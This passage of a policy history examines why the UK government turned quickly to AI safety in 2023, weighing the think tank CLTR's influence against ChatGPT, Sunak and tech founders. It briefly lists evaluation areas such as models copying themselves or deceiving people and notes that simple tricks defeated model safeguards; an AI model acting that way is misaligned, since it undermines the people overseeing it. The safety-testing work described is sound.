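These meetings could explain why Sunak took the subject up personally, but Dunn published his article three years later, most of his sources were anonymous, and he gave no exact dates. If Altman's demonstration was before 29 March, it made little difference to the white paper. If Hassabis's briefing was at or after the May meeting, it came too late to explain why the two sides were already discussing existential threats.

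Not all the companies were in favour. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained that the emphasis on safety was putting people off AI. The companies that did ask for government action may also have had mixed motives. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, points out that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential but was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. The warnings could still have been sincere, and Sunak could have believed them whether or not they were.

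Shortly after ChatGPT's release, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also warned Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, that "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, carried huge risks. Dunn's sources recall that Hinton was particularly worried that such a system could persuade people to do almost anything. People in government were therefore discussing the dangers of persuasive AI when CLTR's papers on AI were only a few months old, and Hinton did not need a think tank to arrange the meeting.

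Downing Street also had technical advisers whose jobs came from an earlier attempt to reform the civil service. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser until November 2020, had recruited scientists and set up a data team known as 10DS. De Zoete had worked with him in the education ministry and on the campaign to leave the European Union. The people in this network had their own reasons for wanting experts in government. In September 2023 the taskforce was working with 10DS to get computing power for its researchers.

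Sunak later put his own staff to work on the taskforce. By September its director was Ollie Ilott, who had run the domestic side of the prime minister's private office. Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, the government's new research funding agency, advised ministers on setting up the taskforce from April, acted as one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit and became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. Because a few people held several roles each, they could move policy quickly, but this also makes it hard to separate one adviser's influence from another's.

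In April, Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning that the race to build "God-like AI" could destroy humanity, and calling on governments and developers to slow it down. It became one of the most widely read articles on the subject that spring. About two months later, Sunak chose him to lead the taskforce.

Hogarth's appointment is strong evidence that Sunak did not object to the essay's argument, but only weak evidence that the essay changed his mind. The government's announcement mentioned Hogarth's investments and his annual report on AI, but not the essay. Sunak had also already met the company heads and announced the summit, so the appointment was partly a result of the change in policy. As chair, Hogarth helped define the taskforce's work.

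### Sunak's interest and competition with other governments

Sunak was interested in technology before 2023. He had spent time in Silicon Valley, and Dunn credits him with understanding the new systems better than most politicians in Westminster. He chaired the government's science and technology council, and the taskforce reported to him. His interest helps to explain why the government moved so fast once he decided to act, because a prime minister can overcome objections that would delay an ordinary department for months.

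But Sunak was already prime minister, and just as interested in technology, when the white paper came out in March, so something else must have changed his priorities by May. Accounts from 2026 may also exaggerate his foresight, since AISI's success has made it flattering to have been involved. Sunak has since taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic, so he too has reasons to prefer a favourable account of his relations with the AI industry.

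Ministers said they wanted to do better than the European Union. In the March white paper, which proposed light-touch regulation, Donelan wrote that leaving the EU had freed Britain to choose rules that would make it an "AI superpower". When the government announced the safety summit in June, it again claimed that leaving the EU allowed Britain to act more quickly. Because the government used the same argument for both policies, competition with the EU can explain why ministers wanted Britain to lead on AI, but not why they chose safety as the way to do it.

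There is less evidence of rivalry with Washington. Sunak announced the summit on a visit to the White House and presented it as a joint effort with allies, and his ministers quoted Biden's view that Britain was well placed to lead. On 30 October, two days before the summit, Biden signed an executive order on AI that went further than British policy by telling companies to share the results of some safety tests with the US government. Both governments had an interest in appearing to lead, but neither set out to compete in public.

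Dunn's less flattering explanation is that Sunak had little option but to bring other governments and companies together, because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and Britain had no leading foundation model of its own. This fits the change in the taskforce's purpose. Ministers had promised sovereign capability in March, but £100 million was far too little to compete with American companies that were spending billions. The same money could make Britain an early leader in testing models built by others, a field in which almost no government had yet invested.

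## People and ideas that passed from the earlier network into the 2023 taskforce

Two people with earlier links to CLTR took prominent roles in the government's AI safety work in 2023. Matt Clifford, who had interviewed some of the people who wrote *Future Proof* for his podcast, advised on the taskforce and represented the prime minister in preparing the summit. Jade Leung, who had contributed to the report and sat on CLTR's board, joined the taskforce in October. Most of the other leaders came from AI research, investment or Downing Street and had no known tie to CLTR. The taskforce took up several ideas that had appeared in *Future Proof*, but its main activity, testing companies' models, was not in the report.

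### Jade Leung

Leung has worked with the Oxford researchers, CLTR, an AI company and the government. She helped found and lead the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, according to GovAI's staff profile, *Jade Leung*. The news site BusinessCloud reports that she was there from 2017 to 2020. She became a director of CLTR in March 2020 and joined OpenAI as a governance and policy adviser in 2021, according to the technology site UKTN (2025).

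She already worked for OpenAI when *Future Proof* came out in June 2021 and stayed on CLTR's board until December 2022, so she held both roles for about eighteen months.

Hogarth announced in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, on 30 October 2023, that Leung had joined from OpenAI. He praised her work there on frontier AI regulation, international governance and safety protocols for future models, and recommended her Oxford doctoral thesis. He did not mention CLTR, whose board she had left ten months earlier. No public account names the person who recruited her.

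Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute four days earlier, so Leung probably arrived too late to help change the government's course from inside the taskforce. She had much more influence afterwards. By May 2024 she was the institute's chief technology officer, according to its *Our fourth progress report* (2024). The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser* (2025) announced her second job, in Downing Street under the Labour prime minister Keir Starmer. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that she replaced Clifford, who had left for personal reasons.

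### Matt Clifford

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology businesses. About a week after the launch of *Future Proof*, he interviewed Mercer, Dannreuther and the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis, and told listeners that reducing catastrophic risk seemed urgent and important after the pandemic. He had therefore heard CLTR's case almost two years before he began advising ministers on the taskforce. No one else close to Sunak in 2023 is known to have had contact with CLTR so early.

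One interview, mostly about biosecurity, is weak evidence that CLTR shaped his views on AI, and he had other sources. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017, four years before the podcast.

In June 2023 Clifford spoke in London at Effective Altruism Global, a conference for the movement's members. Politico reported that he urged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or take a secondment there. He said most people in policy did not know the arguments about risk that most of his audience would recognise. He knew both groups well, and his remark suggests that two years of reports and briefings had reached only a small part of the government. He also warned that talk of an apocalypse rarely persuades policymakers.

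Clifford joined the taskforce's advisory board in August, according to UKTN (2023). When Politico asked about his connections, a government spokesperson replied that he was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement".

### Jess Whittlestone and Markus Anderljung

Whittlestone and Anderljung, who wrote the AI chapter of *Future Proof* with Leung, advised from outside. Whittlestone led CLTR's AI policy work. In August 2023 CLTR told its contacts that she was informally advising several of the science department's policy teams and would soon join the department on secondment one day a week to help with AI policy before the summit.

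Politico saw this update and published the details in September, when CLTR was still arranging the secondment. If she had started in mid-August, she would have done about eleven days' work before the summit, enough to comment on drafts. But Sunak had announced the summit and appointed Hogarth two months before that start date.

Anderljung was a project manager at GovAI when he contributed to *Future Proof*. By September 2023 he was GovAI's head of policy and had also worked as a specialist adviser to the Cabinet Office. In its annual report for 2023, GovAI described a survey in which experts from companies, universities and civil society largely agreed on what frontier AI companies should do to manage risks, and said the results had circulated widely among British and EU policymakers. GovAI often worked with CLTR but could reach officials without it.

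### The taskforce's other leaders

The table lists the people who led the taskforce and the early AI Safety Institute, along with Rajkumar, the science secretary's adviser, who helped hire them.

| Person | Role and start | Came from | Known earlier tie to CLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Adviser to Donelan, April 2023 | Doctoral research at Cambridge | None |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, June 2023 | Technology investment | None |
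| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board, August 2023 | Entrepreneur First and ARIA | Interviewed its founders in 2021 |
| Ollie Ilott | Director, by September 2023 | The prime minister's private office | None |
| Yarin Gal | Research director, September 2023 | Machine learning at Oxford | None |
| David Krueger | Researcher helping to plan the programme, September 2023 | Machine learning at Cambridge | None |
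| Jade Leung | Senior hire, October 2023 | OpenAI | Director and contributor to *Future Proof* |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Research director, October 2023 | Humane Intelligence, which tests AI for social harms | None |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, February 2024 | Google DeepMind | None |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director, February 2024 | Cognitive neuroscience at Oxford | None |

"None" means there is no public record of a job, a board seat or joint work. Some of these people may have met CLTR's staff privately, but eight of the ten seem to have reached the government by other routes.

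Sunak chose Hogarth, and Donelan recruited Rajkumar. Hogarth (2024) recalled in *AI Safety Institute* that one candidate doubted they would ever get someone like Irving when he and Rajkumar were hiring the first researchers in July 2023. Krueger was one of Rajkumar's academic supervisors, so Rajkumar may have brought him in.

Apart from Clifford, the first advisory board consisted of two AI researchers (Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano), three national security officials and a doctor. None of them had a known link to CLTR. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, the taskforce's research team included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations.

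By the end of October the taskforce had eleven partner organisations, and CLTR, GovAI and CSER were not among them. The taskforce was looking for people who could run experiments on AI models. CLTR did not do this, so its absence is weak evidence of whether officials wanted its policy advice.

### Which ideas had appeared in Future Proof

| Part of the taskforce's work | In *Future Proof*? | Other possible sources |
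|---|---|---|
| Hiring technical experts | Yes | The Vaccine Taskforce, which also relied on outsiders |
| Measuring how capable AI is becoming | Yes | AI companies' own tests |
| Computing power for safety research | Yes | American proposals, the Future of Compute Review |
| Research on interpretability | Yes | Universities and AI companies |
| Testing companies' models before release | No | ARC Evals, working with OpenAI and Anthropic |
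| Early access to companies' models | No | The companies' promise of June 2023 |

The two plans for technical experts had the same purpose, but Ord and colleagues wanted to spread specialists across Parliament and the departments to check the AI that the government and critical industries were using. Hogarth put his researchers in one team to study models that companies were still building. He admitted that the government could not match the companies' salaries, so he tried to attract people by stressing the importance of the work.

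The argument for public computing power is the closest match in wording. In October 2023 Hogarth complained, as Ord and colleagues had, that academic researchers had far less computing power than those in industry, and he called the gap a "compute divide". That phrase also appears in a footnote to *Future Proof*, quoted from the American security commission on AI, so Hogarth could have picked it up from many places. By then the taskforce had helped the science department and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that safety researchers would share with other scientists.

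The taskforce prepared ten-minute demonstrations for the summit on four subjects: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress. All four have a counterpart in *Future Proof*, by Ord and colleagues, which warned about misuse, gradual damage to society and AI with the wrong goals, and called for the government to monitor progress. But *Future Proof* took its classification of risks from an article on Lawfare, an American website about law and national security. Researchers had also raised concerns about misuse and loss of control by 1972, long before CLTR existed. The overlap shows that the two groups read the same literature, but it is little evidence of who persuaded whom.

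The taskforce learned how to test models mainly from people who had already done it. ARC Evals, an American non-profit, had examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Leung, who came from CLTR's early circle, co-wrote *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a paper on such tests that GovAI lists among her main publications. But she worked on it as a specialist at OpenAI, and CLTR's 2021 recommendations did not include such tests.

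The AI Safety Institute later organised its tests under four headings:

- Misuse, which covers whether a model makes it easier to carry out cyberattacks or build chemical and biological weapons.
- Societal impacts, which covers how models affect the people who use them and what people use them for.
- Autonomous systems, which covers whether a model can copy itself, deceive people or create more powerful models.
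- Safeguards, which covers how easily an attacker can get around a model's protections.

The institute's work on safeguards most resembles the stress-testing proposed in *Future Proof*, in which friendly hackers would attack the government's own computers. In April 2024 the institute tested public models in a similar way and found that even basic tricks could defeat their protections.

### What CLTR published in 2023

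CLTR's best-documented contact with Downing Street was in the summer of 2023. In July it joined GovAI, academics and employees of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft in publishing a paper on regulating frontier AI. Leung, then still at OpenAI, co-wrote it. The paper explored whether companies should need a licence to develop the most powerful models. According to the update that Politico saw, CLTR then presented it at Number 10 to Sunak's special advisers on AI and senior officials from the science department.

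By early September ministers had said that the summit would focus on frontier AI and had added "frontier" to the taskforce's name. CLTR may have helped to spread the term, but the AI companies used it too and could speak to Sunak directly. Ministers did not take up licensing, which would have been much harder to agree to than a change of name.

In August CLTR published a second paper with a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) was meant to help officials choose between policies by tracing each risk back to where it starts. It divided the life of an AI system into three stages (design and training, first use, and gradual spread through society) and recommended dealing with each risk as early as possible. Its five authors included Whittlestone and Shahar Avin of CSER,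 who had earlier sent evidence to the House of Lords committee.

They made nine recommendations. Some continued earlier work, such as a call for better ways to measure AI progress, now including its effects on jobs. They also wanted the government to forbid autonomous AI agents in critical infrastructure and to explain why people must control the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. This went further than *Future Proof*, which proposed keeping AI out of nuclear command.

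Other recommendations would require developers to report on their models to regulators, assess the impact of frontier systems before release and monitor them afterwards. The government would also explore licensing, registration and legal liability. Eighteen months earlier, CLTR's requests on AI had concerned only the government's own knowledge and staff.

Janjeva and colleagues also disagreed with the summit's direction. They noted that public attention had moved towards existential risk, and wrote that present harms "remain largely unaddressed". They wanted the government to consult people already harmed by automation, and warned that industry could shape policy to suit its commercial interests.

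### The critics' account

Politico made the most detailed case that effective altruists had captured the government's agenda. It found that the movement's donors had supported three of the four partner organisations it examined. The Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. ARC Evals' parent organisation had received smaller sums from other donors in the movement and $3.25 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also paid for much of CLTR's work.

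Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, which drew on research by the journalistic non-profit The Citizens, looked at individuals' financial ties. Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders within the movement. Christiano had been an adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he worked at the time. Bengio's research institute in Montreal had accepted about $10 million from Google since 2016. The Citizens asked why the government had not picked researchers with a different outlook.

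Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argued that a focus on future models makes the companies that build them seem indispensable to any discussion, and that officials then spend less time on bias, privacy and copyright, where the same companies could face new rules now. Jack Stilgoe, who worked on a publicly funded programme on responsible AI, worried that a narrow range of interests would take over the taskforce.

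AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies the effects of automated systems, later objected to the philosophy behind the movement. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp criticised the longtermist method of multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability, under which even a 1 per cent chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today. They argued that the probability is only a guess, and that the method leaves out human rights because they can't be quantified.

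This criticism applies to some longtermist arguments, but the taskforce did not need those arguments. Hogarth warned mainly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which could harm people alive today, and a government could reasonably want to prevent that harm without giving any weight to future generations.

The evidence that present harms were given lower priority is mixed. Bias and privacy were missing from the summit's objectives. Chowdhury, whom the taskforce had hired partly to study social harms, gave up her role as research director within about three months, though Hogarth said she did so partly to concentrate on other projects. On the other hand, Krueger also left, the summit included a demonstration on harm to society, and Summerfield took over a permanent programme on societal impacts. The institute has not published how it divided its budget between these subjects.

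There is stronger evidence of company ties than of a philosophical takeover. By October, the taskforce's partners included Faculty, an AI company in which Hogarth had previously invested. It is unclear whether the holdings he agreed to sell when he became chair included Faculty.

The critics also got some things wrong. Politico claimed that effective altruists broadly want to build superintelligent AI "at all costs", although the same article linked the movement to the open letter calling for a pause. Byline Times described the movement as centred on "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate more), which is only one of the options its members discuss.

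### How those involved replied

A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced AI policy and said the taskforce also aimed to spread the benefits of AI. The science department did not answer Byline Times's questions about conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Michael Levine, said that people in the movement had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees supported strong regulation against the industry's wishes.

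Whittlestone told Politico that she shared the critics' concern about companies dominating the debate and had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit. This was consistent with the paper she had just published with the Turing Institute. CLTR's spokesperson said the organisation was independent and worked on all kinds of risk, from immediate to long-term.

Haydn Belfield of CSER, who had written the research chapter of *Future Proof*, gave the most surprising reply. He said that organisations like his had lobbied the government for years and that ministers now seemed more receptive, but "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it". He thought the world had simply got worse. Belfield identified as an effective altruist and could easily have claimed some of the credit, so his modesty deserves some weight.

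### What the critics found about CLTR

Most of the criticism was not about CLTR. Byline Times, The Citizens and AlgorithmWatch did not discuss it at all. Politico gave it a small part in a long article and made four main points:

1. **The donor.** Politico identified the Survival and Flourishing Fund as CLTR's primary funder, which the fund's published grants confirm. It also reported that Jaan Tallinn, who gave the money, had been an early investor in DeepMind and one of its directors. CLTR's largest donor therefore had a past financial interest in an AI company, but there is no evidence that he used his grants to influence its advice.
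2. **The secondment.** Luke Kemp, an affiliate of CSER, said that there had been a push to move people from existential risk organisations into policymaking, and that he had objected. He argued that nobody could trust researchers as objective if they had such close connections to the bodies they were trying to regulate. Whittlestone's planned secondment fits his description.
3. **The paper with company employees.** CLTR did write about the regulation of frontier AI with staff from the companies that such rules would cover. Critics of licensing argued that it could protect the leading companies from smaller competitors.
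4. **The meeting in Downing Street.** CLTR's own update is the only source for this, but CLTR wrote it soon after the event, and it names the type of officials who attended.

Politico missed that Leung sat on CLTR's board while she worked for OpenAI, which is the strongest evidence of a company tie. *Future Proof* also thanks a Jack Clark, almost certainly the former OpenAI policy director who co-founded Anthropic in 2021. These connections make it harder to treat CLTR and the AI companies as entirely separate influences on the government.

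Except for the early funding, everything Politico reported about CLTR dates from July 2023 or later, after Sunak had announced the summit and Hogarth had taken over the taskforce. The article is therefore good evidence that CLTR gained access to Downing Street once ministers were interested in AI safety, but not that CLTR caused that interest.

*Future Proof* included discrimination and unemployment among the dangers of AI, and the August paper covered present harms prominently, so the charge that CLTR pushed such harms aside does not fit its published work well. Nobody outside those meetings knows which risks CLTR's staff emphasised in private. The only paper CLTR is known to have presented in Downing Street that summer was the one on frontier models.

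## Whether the groundwork explains the speed

Ministers published their light-touch plan for AI on 29 March 2023, and 81 days later Hogarth took over a taskforce whose main job was now safety. The arrival of ChatGPT, Sunak's own decision and his contact with technology founders explain the timing better than the work of CLTR and its collaborators, who had spent more than three years urging officials to take extreme risks seriously. Their groundwork probably affected some of the details and some of the staffing, but the evidence fits poorly with the idea that it made the quick change possible.

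### Four explanations

People who disagree about CLTR's influence often mean different things by it. There are four main explanations for the speed:

- The groundwork explanation is that CLTR and its collaborators caused it. Without their work before March 2023, the government would have taken at least six months longer to call a safety summit and turn the taskforce towards safety, or would never have done so.
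- The shock explanation is that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public warnings, together with Sunak's choice to respond, would have produced the same programme at about the same time if CLTR had never existed.
- The founders explanation is that a separate network of technology entrepreneurs, company heads and Downing Street advisers persuaded Sunak. Without them, the shock would have led only to the programme of national capability that ministers first announced.
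- The shaping explanation is that the groundwork affected what the programme contained and who worked on it, but not when it began.

The six-month threshold is arbitrary. Some threshold is necessary, though, because almost any useful advice could have saved officials a few days.

The groundwork and shock explanations contradict each other, but the shaping explanation is compatible with either the shock or the founders explanation. So even if Hogarth or Altman persuaded Sunak, CLTR could still have had some influence.

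### What Kingdon meant by a policy window

The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of a policy window in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that he divided policymaking into three separate streams. The problem stream contains issues competing for attention, the policy stream contains ideas and solutions developed inside and outside government, and the political stream contains factors such as the national mood. When a window opens, people have a short time to join the streams and get a subject onto the government's agenda. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They invest a lot of time and energy in a change and persuade policymakers that their preferred solution fits a problem already causing concern.

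In spring 2023, ChatGPT and the open letters made AI a pressing problem, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead on it. Several proposals were already available, including *Future Proof*, the AI Council's plan for sovereign capability, and the tests that ARC Evals had run on unreleased models.

Kingdon's theory gives only limited support to the claim that CLTR's groundwork explains the government's speed. Advocates usually wait for events to open a policy window, so a think tank with a good proposal is more likely to affect what a government does than when it acts. But preparation can still save time, because a government with a ready proposal has less to work out once the window opens. This is the most plausible version of the groundwork explanation, and researchers can test it by checking whether British officials had a usable plan in the spring of 2023.

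Researchers also tend to use Kingdon's terms loosely. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the theory, but only 334 with abstracts that described applying or testing it. An earlier review of the field found that researchers used the same terms without agreeing on their definitions. A researcher can easily call the months before any policy change a window, and anyone who lobbied then an entrepreneur. Kingdon also wanted to explain how subjects reach the agenda, which only partly explains how quickly a government acts on them.

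### How process tracing tests an explanation

Nobody can rerun 2023 without CLTR, and a single case is too few for statistics. Process tracing is a method for such cases. Researchers work out what evidence each explanation should have left at each step, and then look for it. They sort the evidence into four tests, according to how much it can prove:

- A straw in the wind makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. The word "non-aligned" in the National AI Strategy is an example, because it suggests that a specialist influenced the drafters but does not identify the specialist.
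- A hoop test is one that a true explanation has to pass. If CLTR caused the speed, somebody involved in the decisions of April to June 2023 must have come across its arguments beforehand. Failing the test would rule the explanation out, but passing it proves little.
- A smoking gun is evidence that nearly proves an explanation, because it would be very surprising otherwise. A briefing to Sunak from May 2023 that copied CLTR's proposals would be one. The lack of such a document would not clear the suspect, so to speak, since officials might have passed on the advice in conversation.
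- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. Single pieces of evidence rarely do this, so researchers usually have to combine several weaker ones.

Sorting evidence into these categories takes judgement. A researcher who believes that officials always record where their ideas come from would treat a missing citation as a failed hoop test, while one who knows how informally advisers work would treat it as a straw in the wind.

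| Explanation | Evidence it must pass | Evidence that would nearly prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwork | Someone who took part in the decisions knew CLTR's case before April 2023 | A ministerial briefing from that spring that reused CLTR's proposals |
| Shock | Ministers changed course after ChatGPT, and Sunak was willing to lead | A record of Sunak asking for a safety programme before any adviser had proposed one |
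| Founders | Members of the network reached Sunak before he settled on safety | A dated note in which one of them proposed the taskforce's new role |
| Shaping | The programme included people or ideas from the groundwork | Drafts that officials changed on CLTR's advice |

### Evidence on the groundwork

The groundwork explanation narrowly passes its hoop test, so it remains possible. Clifford had interviewed CLTR's founders in 2021 and was advising ministers by April 2023. But he also knew the heads of the leading AI companies, who could have told him much the same about AI's dangers.

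If CLTR had convinced officials before ChatGPT, their plans from early 2023 should show it. But ministers announced the taskforce in March without mentioning safety, and the white paper had one sentence on catastrophic risks. Officials may have accepted the argument but had no reason to use it until Sunak took an interest, in which case they should have been able to act from a prepared plan once he did.

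The negotiations over access to AI models suggest that they had no such plan. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the companies promised Sunak early access when he met the three chief executives in May. When he announced it in June, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what "access" meant. The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then ask for the same.

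Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. The two sides then had to agree on secrecy. The companies promised not to keep logs of the government's tests, and the testers would use harmless substitutes for classified information. Officials who had planned a testing programme in advance would probably have settled these questions, or at least known which kind of access to ask for. CLTR's main report, *Future Proof*, contained no plan for testing companies' models, so it could not have saved them this work.

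### Evidence on the shock and Sunak's choice

The order of events and ministers' own words both support the shock explanation. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that startled Americans in 1957 and led them to spend heavily on science. They wrote this a year after ChatGPT came out, to justify a new institute, so it reflects how they wanted to present the decision as well as why they took it.

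Sunak's later account is similar. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalled the company heads telling him in May 2023 that AI was advancing faster and faster. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he said. The article traces the institute to that meeting.

Sunak plays a more active part in TIME's account. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said that he surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to the risks. He also invited them to the summit, two weeks before he announced it. Both accounts could be right, since Sunak may have arrived worried and left more worried.

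TIME's sources recalled Sunak asking the executives why they had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the Center for AI Safety published that statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak's staff may have seen it early, or the sources may have merged two conversations. If his staff did see it early, Downing Street would have had close contact with the signatories or the campaigners before the statement was public, which would support the founders explanation.

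The Conservative government could also move quickly without years of preparation. *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026) quotes Sunak as saying that a prime minister can have only "a handful of personal priorities" that the whole system knows about. He thought AI should be one of them. The government gave the taskforce "delegated authority" so that Hogarth could decide quickly, as the Vaccine Taskforce had done. Ministers had created the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, within weeks of the first lockdown, when CLTR was five months old.

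ChatGPT alone cannot explain why Sunak chose to focus on safety. Ministers first responded to it by promising a British capability in large language models, and every other rich country had seen the same technology.

### Evidence on the technology founders

The founders' own views can explain that choice, and they did not need CLTR to interest them in AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) records that about 2018, a year or so before CLTR existed, Hogarth was asking whether Britain should have blocked Google's purchase of DeepMind or could still reverse it. He was concerned about national control of an important technology, which is close to the taskforce's original purpose. By April 2023 he was also warning that AI could destroy humanity.

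Members of this network also did much of the work. According to his official UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, de Zoete led the government's AI strategy from Downing Street in 2023 and 2024, including the creation of the institute and the Bletchley summit. TIME reported in a profile of Clifford that he helped design the taskforce that spring and was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies. He believed government needed a direct line to them, because officials had established ways of talking to other governments but not to OpenAI or Anthropic.

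This explanation fits what is known about the six weeks before the summit announcement better than the groundwork explanation does. The known participants had access to Sunak, and the companies, unlike CLTR, could offer him their models. But most of the evidence comes from people describing their own or their colleagues' successes, and the dates of several private meetings are uncertain.

The network was also less separate from CLTR than the explanation requires. Clifford knew CLTR's founders, and Jaan Tallinn had invested in DeepMind before he paid for most of CLTR's early work. People in the companies and the think tanks had been reading the same books about dangerous AI for years. The AI companies' founders could have persuaded Sunak without CLTR, but perhaps not without the Oxford and Cambridge researchers who developed the arguments. Much of that research was older than CLTR, so its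 influence should not be counted as CLTR's.

### Evidence that the groundwork shaped the programme

The shaping explanation passes its test easily, mainly because it is such a modest claim. Leung went from CLTR's board to OpenAI and then to a senior post in the taskforce, and CLTR arranged to lend Whittlestone to the science department. Several ideas in *Future Proof* also appeared in the taskforce's work, though all of them could have come from other sources.

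The programme's design owed more to others. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute. He attributed its success to "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". He was explaining why the institute worked well, not why ministers created it so quickly, but CLTR could not have provided anything on his list except perhaps some of the talent.

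Rajkumar, who had no known tie to CLTR, is a better candidate for the specialist who did the groundwork inside government. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (August 2024) called him a leading figure behind the summit and reported that he had advised the technology department and its predecessor for two years. He would therefore have started before ChatGPT's release, although accounts from 2023 say he became Donelan's adviser that April. He may have done other work for the government first. If so, ministers had their own source of advice on frontier AI before the turn.

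CLTR's influence on the programme was therefore probably small until the summit, and may have grown once Leung became one of the institute's leaders. The effect of her appointment is hard to attribute to CLTR, since CLTR did not train her and the taskforce hired her from OpenAI.

### Comparison with other countries

If early philanthropic work on AI policy made governments act faster, countries with more of it should have set up AI safety bodies sooner or spent more on them. For each country, the table uses the first national body set up to test advanced AI or coordinate that testing.

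| Country | Early philanthropic work on AI policy | First AI safety body | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | CLTR, GovAI and CSER, with access to officials | Taskforce, April 2023, refocused in June; institute, November 2023 | £100 million at first |
| United States | Much larger sums, mostly for security research in Washington | Institute, announced November 2023 | About $10 million a year |
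| Canada | Little known; donors mainly supported technical research | Institute, November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| France | Little known | Institute, January 2025 | Shared existing agencies; no separate budget known |
| Japan | Little known | Institute, February 2024 | Part of an existing agency; no comparable figure known |

The American case fits the groundwork explanation least well. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University in Washington, which was about thirteen times what CLTR had raised before the 2023 turn. Yet the American AI safety institute came later than the British taskforce and had much less money. Philanthropic policy work was evidently not enough to produce a quick, well-funded testing body.

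But the Georgetown group studied security and competition with China more than extinction risk, so it is not closely equivalent to CLTR. The American government also used its legal powers sooner, in Biden's executive order of October 2023. Its institute was smaller partly because Congress was reluctant to pay for one.

The gap in budgets is also smaller than it looks. TIME wrote that the British institute had around ten times the American budget, and The New York Times compared £360 million of British government money with about $10 million for the American centre this year. Both appear to compare several years of British funding with one year of American spending. Britain's budget is still far larger on any reasonable reading.

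Canada's experience suggests that having famous scientists was not enough to make a government act quickly either. Bengio and Hinton both worked there, and their warnings helped alarm other governments, but Canada opened its institute a year after Britain. Japan had no well-known group like CLTR and still opened an institute 104 days after the British launch. France had a promising developer, Mistral, so its ministers had more reason than Sunak to concentrate on growth.

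These dates are not independent of one another, however. TIME's profile of Clifford named the United States and Japan among the countries that had copied the British institute. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced her country's institute at Sunak's summit. Without that summit, Raimondo might have announced it later, and Japan might not have set one up. The later dates are therefore better evidence of the effect of Britain's example than of how fast each country would have moved alone.

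Britain was the first to act and had a small group advising officials directly on extreme risks, which fits the groundwork explanation. But it also had DeepMind's headquarters, a prime minister unusually interested in technology and no British-owned leading model developer. Five countries are too few to separate these causes. The comparison is more useful for ruling out simple claims, such as that philanthropic money is enough, than for measuring CLTR's effect.

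### Comparison with biosecurity

A comparison within Britain avoids many of these differences. CLTR worked on biosecurity at the same time as AI, dealt with many of the same officials and used the same report. From March 2020 it had a specialist in both subjects on its board. COVID-19 was a far greater shock than ChatGPT. If CLTR's groundwork were the main reason the government moved quickly on AI, the government should have adopted CLTR's biosecurity proposals at least as quickly.

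The government moved much more slowly on biosecurity than on AI. It published its new Biological Security Strategy in June 2023, 39 months after the first national lockdown, and ministers never created the national biosecurity centre that CLTR wanted. They set up a permanent AI institute eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Apart from the Biosecurity Leadership Council, CLTR had less success on biosecurity, where its proposals were more developed, than on AI.

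Ministers did act quickly in other ways after the pandemic began, setting up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 and announcing a new health protection agency that August. CLTR had only just begun serious work, so it cannot have been responsible for either. In both biosecurity and AI, the government moved fast when a crisis had the prime minister's attention. CLTR's influence is easiest to see in smaller decisions, some of them made years later.

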